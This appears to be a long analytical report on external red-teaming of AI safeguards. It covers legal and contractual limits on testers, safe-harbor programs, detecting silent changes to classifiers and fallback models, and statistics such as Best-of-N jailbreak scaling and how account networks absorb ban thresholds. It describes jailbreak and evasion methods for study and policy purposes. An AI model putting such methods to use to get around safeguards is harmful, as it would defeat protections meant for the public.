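Anthropic's figures support the second half of this objection. The company wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), Anthropic said that a new account replaces each one it bans, and that one network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once.

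In September 2026 Anthropic reported a larger operation, which it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly three million a day. At that peak rate, the operation could have sent as many queries in less than six hours as AISI sent in its entire search. Rate limits on individual accounts do little against an organization of this size.

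These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and they cover only the accounts it found. They also concern copying a model rather than jailbreaking it. The copiers mostly wanted help with coding and reasoning, which a classifier for biological weapons isn't designed to flag. The 3,500 accounts attributed to Alibaba averaged about 43,000 exchanges each, whereas an account in the worked example lasts for 20 exchanges.

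A heavily flagged search would be much harder for the same networks. At ten flags per account, 3,500 accounts could absorb 35,000 flags and the network of 20,000 could absorb 200,000, but the search in the example draws 330,000. The larger network would have to replace about 13,000 accounts to finish, while the provider was looking for this pattern. That might be possible for a large company or a government, but it is far beyond most criminals.

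Bans can therefore reduce harm even if some attackers get around them. They make the attack slower and more expensive, and a slower attack gives the provider more time to notice it and change the classifier. Some evidence also suggests that attackers respond to difficulty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu first went after the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but gave up when the defenses proved harder to get through and turned to the older Opus 4.6. This is only modest support, because Infobae does not report whether bans were among those defenses, and Zhipu still carried on, though with a weaker model than it wanted.

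The objection is stronger when applied to testing. A researcher who stops after ten flags learns very little about a strong safeguard, and slowing criminals down, however much, doesn't make up for that. But a provider can ban other users and still leave a known tester's accounts open, recording when it would have closed them, as the developer does in Clymer and colleagues' example. The tester can then finish the search, and anyone reading the results can see how many accounts an ordinary attacker would have lost.

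## What do contracts and the law allow an outside tester to do?

GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts and did not tell the developers about the test. A private researcher who did the same today would break the terms of at least three of the four companies, and asking for permission first would alert the companies to the test.

The rules differ between companies and change often. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) found substantial differences between the terms of five AI providers as of November 2025. At least two of the policies below have changed since then.

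### What the terms forbid

The table draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026). OpenAI's policies are in force from November 20, 2026. The maker of Grok, formerly xAI, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI.

| Company | What the policy forbids | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
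| OpenAI | "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Case-by-case approval for specific partners |
| Anthropic | Intentionally bypassing guardrails, for example by "jailbreaking or prompt injection" | Prior authorization from Anthropic |
| Google | Content that facilitates "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters" | Possible on scientific or educational grounds, among others, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm |
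| SpaceXSI | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | Members of an "official Red Team" and people with written consent |

OpenAI's wording is the broadest. If a tester asks the cooking assistant for 20 dessert recipes in plain words and counts the refusals, a rule against jailbreaking would not apply, because the tester has bypassed nothing. OpenAI's wording would still cover the test, because it is unsolicited safety testing. The same policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within its limits, but it doesn't define where evaluation ends and safety testing begins.

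Google's exception is generous, but the policy describes no way to request it, so a researcher may not know whether it applies until Google objects. SpaceXSI's rule is easier to follow. An earlier xAI policy required the company's "official blessing", but the current one requires written consent, which a tester can at least show in a dispute.

Anthropic's policy permits security research on computer systems with the owner's authorization or within a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. This permission is part of the rules on hacking and doesn't apply to the separate rule against jailbreaking Claude. The policy also forbids banned users from returning through another account. It states that running into a block is not in itself a violation, so a refusal alone doesn't mean a researcher has broken the rules.

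### Programs that give permission

OpenAI runs several programs for outsiders, but most exclude jailbreaks. The main exception is a private program on biological misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the program's reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the previous version, required a single prompt that would get answers to five questions without triggering moderation. Its non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding.

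Keeping successful prompts secret is reasonable, but the agreement also bars testers from publishing failed attempts. If 50 experts spend a month on the challenge and nobody wins, outsiders can't judge whether the safeguard was strong or the attempts were weak.

OpenAI's public programs offer less. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that excludes jailbreaks, although the company may consider a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. The program does accept reports of weaknesses that let people evade account bans.

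The policy for OpenAI's older security bug bounty is harder to interpret. In a November 2025 version, OpenAI lists jailbreaks as out of scope but promises a safe harbor for research on "model issues" if it follows the policy. The policy also takes precedence over OpenAI's other agreements where they conflict. A tester could argue that the safe harbor therefore overrides the rule against unsolicited safety testing. But OpenAI could answer that it never authorized out-of-scope tests, and few researchers would want to risk their accounts on the tester's argument.

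Verified-user programs reduce refusals for approved professionals, but they aren't designed for testing safeguards. OpenAI's program for security professionals, called Daybreak, covers certain models. Individual applicants need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's usage policies still apply, so approval doesn't authorize anyone to test OpenAI's own safeguards. Anthropic has similar programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Even for a tester with permission, such an account would be a poor choice because its safeguards are weaker than an ordinary customer's.

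### What US law adds

A company can respond to a breach of contract by suing or by closing the account. To win damages, it generally has to prove that the breach caused a loss, which would be difficult if a researcher collected some harmful answers and never used them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users, sends most disputes to private arbitration but lets OpenAI ask a court for an order to stop abuse of its services. Organizations face an extra risk because they agree to cover OpenAI's costs if their use of the product leads someone else to sue.

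Closing an account is much easier. Under the same terms, OpenAI only has to determine that a user broke the rules or could cause harm. The user can appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI.

Criminal law is less clear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. This reading favors testers, because a jailbreak is a message sent through an interface that every customer may use. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. A prosecutor might also argue that a filter puts the answers it blocks off limits.

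A tester who continues after a ban is in a weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The case concerned collecting user data, but a court might apply the same reasoning to a banned tester who opens a new account to finish a test.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but that policy may not protect someone who tests a chatbot's refusals. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, welcomes the policy but says "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Security research normally means looking for a flaw that endangers a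 computer system or its users. A model that explains how to build a weapon has caused a safety problem, but nobody has broken into a computer system. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its process for cataloguing security vulnerabilities, so a tester who called a jailbreak a security flaw would be contradicting the company's own classification.

The Justice Department's policy also applies only to federal prosecutors. A company can still sue for breach of contract, and the CFAA allows civil suits over certain losses.

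Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harmful behavior. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused, following the Copyright Office's recommendation. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them.

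The Office did not rule that jailbreaking violates copyright law. A jailbreak gets an answer out of a model without giving anyone a copy of its code, and it is unclear whether a prompt can count as circumvention. The Office's reasoning supports the view that bans and contracts are the larger obstacle. A prosecution over a few hundred prompts seems unlikely under any of these laws, but a university's lawyers may still hesitate to approve a project because they can't rule one out.

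### Two kinds of safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. The paper suggests that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers get protected accounts. A company that made this decision itself could reserve the protection for testers it expects to be friendly.

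The argument for both promises is that researchers avoid work that might get their accounts banned. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research through an implied threat of bans. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief based on the 2024 paper, goes further and claims that companies often suspend researchers who report flaws. Both come from the same group, so neither independently confirms the other. It is also hard to measure how much research the threat prevents, because there is no record of studies that nobody started.

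There is better evidence that users knew little about enforcement when the group was writing. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Researchers could not easily predict what would get them banned or find out the reason afterward.

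Companies have reason to be cautious about both promises, especially the technical one. A flagged question about a pathogen looks the same whether a researcher or a terrorist sent it, and a terrorist would claim to be a researcher. To protect honest testers' accounts, a company has to identify the testers in advance and trust whoever vetted them. A promise not to sue doesn't require this, because the company can read the report before deciding whether the work followed the rules. The legal promise is therefore fairly easy to make, and it is hard to see a good reason to refuse it.

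Another reason OpenAI gives for excluding jailbreaks from its security bounty is that they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix one by one. That is a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it doesn't justify forbidding people to look for them, since OpenAI asks researchers to report such problems through a different form.

A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, focuses on what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It proposes standard report forms, disclosure programs that cover more than conventional security flaws, and a central body that passes reports to every affected company. A central body would help with jailbreaks because some work on more than one model. Someone who finds a jailbreak on Claude has no reliable way to warn Google that Gemini may have the same weakness, and testing it on Gemini could break Google's rules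 too.

Existing disclosure rules also suit software testing better than safeguard testing. Anthropic's policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, limits researchers to what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. One reproducible answer might prove that a jailbreak works. But a tester needs dozens or hundreds of requests to learn whether it is universal or how often it succeeds, which would exceed that minimum.

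### What companies have adopted

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report a researcher for good-faith work, "including for bypassing technological measures". This promise directly addresses the uncertainty about the CFAA and section 1201. The company also promises that if someone else sues the researcher, it will make it known that the research was in good faith.

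The protection against bans is weaker. An adopting company exempts the research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis", so it should have no grounds to close an account for breaching those terms. But the company doesn't explicitly promise to keep the account open, and an automated system could close it before anyone had read the report. The researcher could then show that the ban was a mistake, but might lose weeks of work first.

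A company can also adopt the framework without allowing tests of its safeguards. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that adoption doesn't change what a program covers, and the protection applies only to systems that the company owns or controls. A shop whose customer-service bot is built on an OpenAI model, for example, could not authorize anyone to test OpenAI's safeguards. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but doesn't name any company that has adopted the new framework.

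Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers firmer protection to a smaller group of testers. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed its chapter on safety and security. They agreed to give some independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for testing or for publishing the results. The evaluators must follow certain rules, including the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

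A ban on technical retaliation presumably covers account closures, so the code comes close to the second promise Longpre and colleagues wanted. But it protects only evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria. It doesn't protect outsiders who test without asking or without the company's knowledge.

### The log4j account closure

In October 2026 a security researcher who posts as "log4j" wrote that OpenAI had disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports that the researcher had earlier posted about gaining administrator control of a 2025 Samsung television to find out what data it collected. The researcher denies using OpenAI's products to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

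By October 28, OpenAI had not confirmed what activity led to the flag. The stated reason for the closure and the denial both come from the researcher, and the link to the television is only an inference from the timing. OpenAI may have acted on something else or made a mistake.

If the researcher's account is right, the case had nothing to do with jailbreaking, and a promise not to sue would not have helped, because nobody threatened to sue. The researcher would have needed a specific explanation and an appeal to someone who understood the work. Kiến Thức adds that the major providers publish no common deadline for deciding appeals. For someone in the middle of a study, a slow appeal can do as much damage as a permanent ban. Kiến Thức also warns that opening a replacement account could hurt the appeal.

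### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that testers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Fable was the public version, with safeguards meant to restrict the hacking abilities of the Mythos models. According to the technology news site Techzine, Fable refused to do a security review of code with known security flaws, but it repaired the code when the testers asked and, after a few more steps, wrote scripts to test the repairs. Anthropic had no system in place to block only foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

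Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped pioneer bug bounties, read the report and thought there had been no jailbreak, because security professionals find, fix and test flaws every day. She joined more than a hundred other experts in asking the government to reverse the restriction, which she warned would hurt defenders more than attackers. She has long worked to protect this kind of research, including in international negotiations on export controls, so she came to the report with a strong view on the policy, but she said she was the only outside expert to have read it.

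Fable was due to return after about three weeks. A later Techzine article identifies Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, as the company that found the bypass. It also reports that less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws when prompted in the same way. Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, as it did, but the comparison with other models is good evidence for that conclusion, because a criminal gains little from bypassing Fable's safeguards to get work that a free model will do.

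Moussouris and the government could have agreed on every fact and still disagreed about whether the testers had jailbroken Fable. If Anthropic meant to stop Fable from finding flaws in code, the testers got around the safeguard by rewording their request. If repairing code was meant to be allowed, Fable responded correctly to the reworded request, and the mistake was refusing the first one. An outsider can't tell which from the transcript alone, because it depends on what Anthropic intended the safeguard to block.

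After the episode, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating bypasses by factors such as how much capability an attacker gains, how easily the attacker can turn the bypass into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. This bypass would score near the top for ease of discovery, since a programmer might find it by accident, but low for capability gained, since it added little to what other models offered. A single label such as "jailbreak" doesn't show that difference, and the government responded as if the bypass were serious in every respect.

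Techzine lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in the shared-scale effort and notes that OpenAI was missing, although OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which has issued its own draft scale. A shared scale would help only if people other than the developer also did the scoring. Developers have a reason to score bypasses of their own models low, while a competitor or a worried official may score them high. HackerOne's guidance advises that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and the same principle would make sense for severity.

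Neither Techzine article mentions any threat to sue or ban the people who found the bypass, so a safe harbor would not have changed the outcome. But their finding contributed to customers losing two models for weeks, and Fable's new safeguards were set to block some plainly harmless work. A tester who expects that kind of reaction might keep quiet about a minor flaw, and one who wants attention might exaggerate it. Testers can reduce both problems by running the same requests on a few weaker models and including the results in the report, so that readers can see how much the bypass adds to what those models can already do.

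## How can anyone test a safeguard that changes without notice?

Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model returned to customers in 2026 under the same name. A jailbreak that worked before the withdrawal might fail on the restored version, and anyone who repeated an old test without knowing about the change would misread the result. This change was in the news, but a provider can change a safeguard without telling anyone.

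### What can change behind one name

A provider may change the model itself by training it further or by quantizing it, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save computation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists both among the changes that an API's users may face, along with changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

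The classifiers can change while the model stays the same. If the owner of the cooking assistant lowers the dessert filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.40, the filter will start blocking a disguised cake request that scores 0.45, but the assistant will still answer questions about bread as before.

Two accounts can also be treated differently on the same day, for example if only one belongs to a verified-user program like the one in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. An account's past matters too. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that after repeated flags, OpenAI's coding tool can send all of a user's requests to a weaker model until the user resolves the flags or the restriction lapses.

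A test result can change even when the provider has changed nothing. Anthropic notes that its checks on Fable cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. A prompt that involves a web search could pass the checks on Monday and fail them on Thursday because somebody edited a web page.

### When a different model answers

Testers have the most trouble when another model answers a flagged request. OpenAI does this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for suspicious hacking activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. API logs show which model answered, but when the page was written, only a test version of the coding tool displayed a notice. An announcement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* also describes the notices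 as planned, though the system was already rerouting users. Someone testing through the tool at that time could easily have credited GPT-5.2's answers to the newer model.

OpenAI's checks initially applied to whole accounts, and the company said it would move to checking individual requests in most cases. Checks on whole accounts are worse for a tester because the harmless questions used for comparison also go to the substitute model. OpenAI can also temporarily revoke an organization's API access to some models over suspicious activity. That ends the test, but the API returns a specific error code, so testers can tell it apart from a refusal by the model.

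Anthropic's Fable 5 caused similar problems for companies that measure what models can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The coding app recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. The API refused flagged prompts unless the customer had turned on a fallback. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, found that Opus answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index in place of Fable 5.

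The result can depend on how the tester counts these answers. Vals AI, another benchmarking company, gave Fable 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when it included Opus's answers, and 55.56% when it counted every refusal as a failure. In a safeguard test, if Opus gives dangerous help after Fable's classifier has flagged the request, the product has failed. But whether Opus helps or refuses, the tester doesn't learn how Fable itself would have responded.

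The website Tech Jacks Solutions claims that before June 11, 2026, flagged Fable sessions got worse output with no sign of the change. This would be the worst case for a tester, but the claim deserves little weight because it comes from a secondary source and doesn't fit the refusals and log entries described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Anthropic later changed the substitute as well. In June, its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* listed Opus 4.8 as the only fallback. According to a later support page, blocked biology and chemistry questions went to Opus 5, while blocked hacking questions still went to Opus 4.8. The same biology question could therefore get a different answer even if neither Fable nor its classifiers had changed.

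The company now discloses when a different model has answered an individual request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that its apps switch models by default and show users a notice. In the API, the response names the model that answered. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also describes sticky routing, in which later requests in a conversation that has fallen back can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, bypassing Fable. A tester who continues the conversation without checking the model's name in each response could spend that hour testing Opus. Leaving the fallback off avoids this confusion, because a blocked request then returns a refusal.

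### Why an attack stops working

Suppose the pastry-chef story gets a cake recipe from the cooking assistant in eight of ten attempts on Monday and in none on Thursday. The owner may have changed the filter to recognize recipes inside stories. In that case, a story about a grandmother's kitchen would fail too, and the safeguard is stronger. Or perhaps the owner only added this one story to a list of blocked texts, and a lightly reworded version would work as well as before. The filter may also be unchanged, and the assistant may now be stricter with the tester's account. Anyone else could then still get the recipe with the original story.

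A developer could truthfully announce that the story no longer works whether it made a general repair or only blocked that one text. To tell which, the tester needs several different versions of the story and a record of how well each worked on Monday. Without that record, a version that fails on Thursday may just have been a poor attack from the start. Rerunning only the original wording can't distinguish a general repair from a block, and OpenAI's replay of the GAO requests had the same weakness. A colleague with a separate account can check whether the tester's account is causing the failures, but the comparison is fair only if both accounts have the same plan and verification status.

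### How many attempts it takes to notice a change

Nobody would miss a fall from eight in ten to none. Against a strong safeguard, however, an attack might work only once in ten attempts, and then ten failures in a row would happen by chance 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The number of attempts needed before and after a suspected change is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

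Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates per attempt, and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power). For a fall in the success rate from 10% to 5%, the formula gives about 435 attempts before the change and 435 after.

The table compares this with two other cases in which a safeguard becomes twice as hard to get past. The last column uses the ten-flag rule from the earlier worked example, assuming every failure is flagged.

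| Success rate, before and after | Attempts in each round | Failures in both rounds | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 58 | About 73 | 7 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 | About 805 | 80 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,673 | About 9,276 | 928 |

Improvements to a safeguard become harder for an outsider to notice as the safeguard gets better. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including those by its biology classifier, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, so a tester may have to pay for failed attacks.

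The flags can also bias the comparison between rounds, which a larger sample can't fix. In the middle case, about 390 of the first 435 attempts fail. If the provider treats the account more strictly after that many flags, the success rate may fall in the second round even though the safeguard hasn't changed for other users. An exemption like the one AISI's accounts had would prevent this.

Testers have to measure regularly, because someone who starts after hearing about a change has no earlier round to compare with. Weekly comparisons at the 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but each round would then need more attempts to detect a change of the same size.

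### Detecting changes from ordinary answers

A cheaper approach is to look for changes in the model's answers to harmless questions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts to test whether they could have come from the same model. For a closed model, the tester can collect one set now and the other later. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the test has to compare how the answers vary rather than check whether they match.

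Their best version counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It then calculates

difference = (average match among old answers) + (average match among new answers) − 2 × (average match between old and new answers)

Suppose two old answers agree on average at 15 of their 50 positions, as do two new ones, but an old and a new answer agree at only 10. The difference is 15 + 15 − 2 × 10 = 10. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about 15 and the difference would be close to zero. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the old and new answers together many times and recalculate the difference each time.

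Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. With a 5% false-alarm rate, their test's median chance of detecting quantization (rounding the model's weights) or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written) was 77.4%. The test was much weaker against one mild form of rounding. It detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This was true when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so new refusal training might also leave traces in answers to harmless questions.

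Swapping one model for another was easier to detect. The researchers compared answers character by character, as a test across different models requires. They detected every swap except some between close relatives in the Llama family, which they detected about 75% of the time. In summer 2024, they also audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1.

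The main weakness for safeguard testing is that the power experiments used only harmless prompts. If a provider tightens a filter that ignores Wikipedia text, the old and new answers to these prompts still come from the same distribution. The test would then report a change 5% of the time, which is its false-positive rate, and collecting more answers would not help.

Harmful prompts can fill some of this gap. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models, using two collections of harmful requests as well as exam questions. It warns that a pass applies only to the prompts in the sample. Even with harmful prompts, the test cannot detect a change to a filter that returns the same error before and after the change.

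Token probabilities allow an even more sensitive test of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token of output and compares the average log probability of each possible token over time. It detected changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. But many current closed models no longer return these probabilities, and, like the text comparison, the method can't detect changes to a separate filter, which don't affect the model's probabilities.

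Borderline questions are a better way to monitor a filter. The cooking tester could keep a fixed set of questions about sweet pancakes and fruit sauces, some of which the dessert filter blocks by mistake. If the filter blocks about half of them, 58 questions in each round are enough to detect a fall to a quarter. A researcher could do the same with legitimate questions about viruses that sometimes set off a biology classifier. Testers can use these questions to detect that a threshold has moved, but they need a new attack to find out whether the safeguard has become harder to break. The questions may also trigger flags.

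### Separating the API's refusals from the model's

A tester who records only whether a request failed can miss a change in one layer if another layer offsets it. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, treats refusals by the API and refusals by the model as separate outcomes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five sets of requests, one of which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. A model scores higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, but refusing the harmful ones counts more.

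The company tests closed models through their developers' own APIs, with whatever filters the APIs include. It runs open models on its own machines without any classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated attacker would face, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. As a result, a closed model can score higher than an open one without having better refusal training.

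In a hypothetical example, a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests to a product in March and again in June.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the API | 60 | 80 |
| Refused by the model | 30 | 10 |
| Answered | 10 | 10 |

The total refusal rate is 90% both times, so a test that ignored the layers would find no change. Separating the layers shows that the classifier is blocking more requests. The model may be exactly the same, although it looks weaker because it refused 30 of the 40 requests that reached it in March but only 10 of 20 in June. The numbers would change in this way if the classifier now caught 20 requests that the model used to refuse. In that case, the stricter classifier has not changed what an attacker can get with these requests, although it might stop an attack that gets past the model.

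Customers of Anthropic's API can make a similar distinction themselves. According to the June billing guide, a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model have the same stop reason, but a "category" field shows which classifier acted. When the field is empty, the source is less certain.

The index relies on common techniques, so it is no substitute for an adaptive attack, but it deals well with scores that change over time. The launch article keeps the scores from launch day, and a separate leaderboard shows the latest ones, so a reader who cites the article knows the date of its scores.

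### What a dated result should record

Two people can meet different safeguards on the same afternoon, so a test report needs more than a date. It should give the time of each attempt, the app or API used, the type of account, and any verification or earlier flags. It should name the model the tester asked for and the model that answered. It should also list the settings, including the system prompt, any web search and any fallback, since each can change the outcome.

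The tester should save the full response to every attempt, including failed ones, with its stop reason and any error code. Readers can then count the results again under a different rule, as Vals AI's two scores allow. If publishing the responses would be dangerous, the tester can give them to a trusted third party and publish only the counts.

Running the same set of harmless and borderline questions immediately before and after the attack would help show whether the product changed during the test. Testers should also report when they told the provider about the attack. For example, anyone who repeats AISI's attack now faces countermeasures that Anthropic and OpenAI developed after AISI warned them.

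### What providers could disclose

The simplest way for developers to help would be to include a version label for the safeguards in every response. Anthropic's refusals include the policy area and the model, but the documented format has no classifier version number. The label could be a random code that changes whenever any layer of the safeguards changes, so it wouldn't have to reveal what had changed. A change log would add the date of each change and the layer affected, for example "biology input classifier, threshold changed".

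A frozen snapshot would be the most useful. If a tester uses the same account on the same day, and an attack works on the old version but fails on the current one, the tester can rule out luck and account history fairly quickly. Providers already do something like this before a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that AISI received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model, and that outside testers shared initial findings so that Anthropic could compare them across snapshots and final versions. Keeping old classifiers also seems feasible, since Anthropic reran its 2025 design on live traffic for its 2026 paper.

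Providers have a security reason to withhold version labels, detailed change logs and public snapshots. An attacker whose jailbreak has just failed faces the same statistical problem as the tester, and a version label would save both of them hundreds of attempts. A detailed change log would reveal weaknesses that other companies' products may still have. A public snapshot would be worse, because attackers could practice on a target that never improves, and any jailbreak that worked on it would keep producing harmful answers.

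These objections are strong against public snapshots and detailed logs, but weaker against a plain label, particularly if the provider releases it late. The provider could record the label for each request and give testers the list 90 days later. Testers could then match each result to a version of the safeguard, while an attacker would learn only that a filter had changed three months earlier.

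## What does it prove when an outside attack fails?

Testers learn less from a failed attack than from a successful one, even when they know exactly which version of the safeguard they attacked. One reproducible jailbreak shows that a safeguard can be broken, but a thousand failed attempts don't prove that it can't be, because the next one may use a new idea.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes the same asymmetry in computer security generally. It adds that a break-in can refute the claim that a set of defenses is enough, but no observation can refute the claim that a particular defense is necessary. A company with layered safeguards can therefore always find a reason to add a layer, but it can never prove that removing one is safe. If the owner of the cooking assistant removes the dessert filter and still nobody gets a cake recipe, the filter might have stopped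 some future attack.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop the way the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories do, through attempts to refute them. If that is right, a failed attack has value only to the extent that it was a serious attempt to refute the security claim.

### Zero successes in 300 attempts

Doctors face a similar problem when an operation has caused no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple rule for this case. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which this chance falls to 5%:

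upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 failed attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, but at that rate an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance, the tester would need about 58,000 failed attempts in a row.

The rule also requires attempts to be independent and to have the same probability of success, as the textbook *Statistics for Business* explains. Ten attempts at each of 30 requests make 300 attempts, but attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to about 10%.

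*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts differ only if the attack or the system involves some randomness. Without it, 300 attempts test no more than one does. To check for this, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. This ratio was at least 0.97 in its main experiments. The check doesn't work on a filter that always returns the same error.

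A bigger problem is that a real attacker chooses different attempts from the tester's. If the tester sent 300 stories about pastry chefs, the 1% limit applies only to further stories of that kind, not to an attack in another language or one that is adjusted after each failure. AISI's automated attack defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after people had spent thousands of hours attacking them by hand, and no confidence limit calculated from those hours would have applied to it.

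### Forecasting from a small budget

When an attack works occasionally, a tester can estimate how often it would work with more attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests to the leading models of the time. They counted a request as broken if any variation worked. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once in plain words broke 0.6% of requests, while trying up to 10,000 variations broke 78%.

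Those models are old, but the shape of the curve is still useful. With N attempts per request, the attack success rate (ASR) by request roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the attack. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor, so two points on the curve are enough to estimate a third. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the calculation, using natural logarithms, goes as follows:

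| Attempts per request | ASR | −log(ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.2% | 0.887 |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 0.467 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 78.2% | 0.467 × (0.467 / 0.887) = 0.246 |
| 10,000 (observed) | 78.0% | 0.249 |

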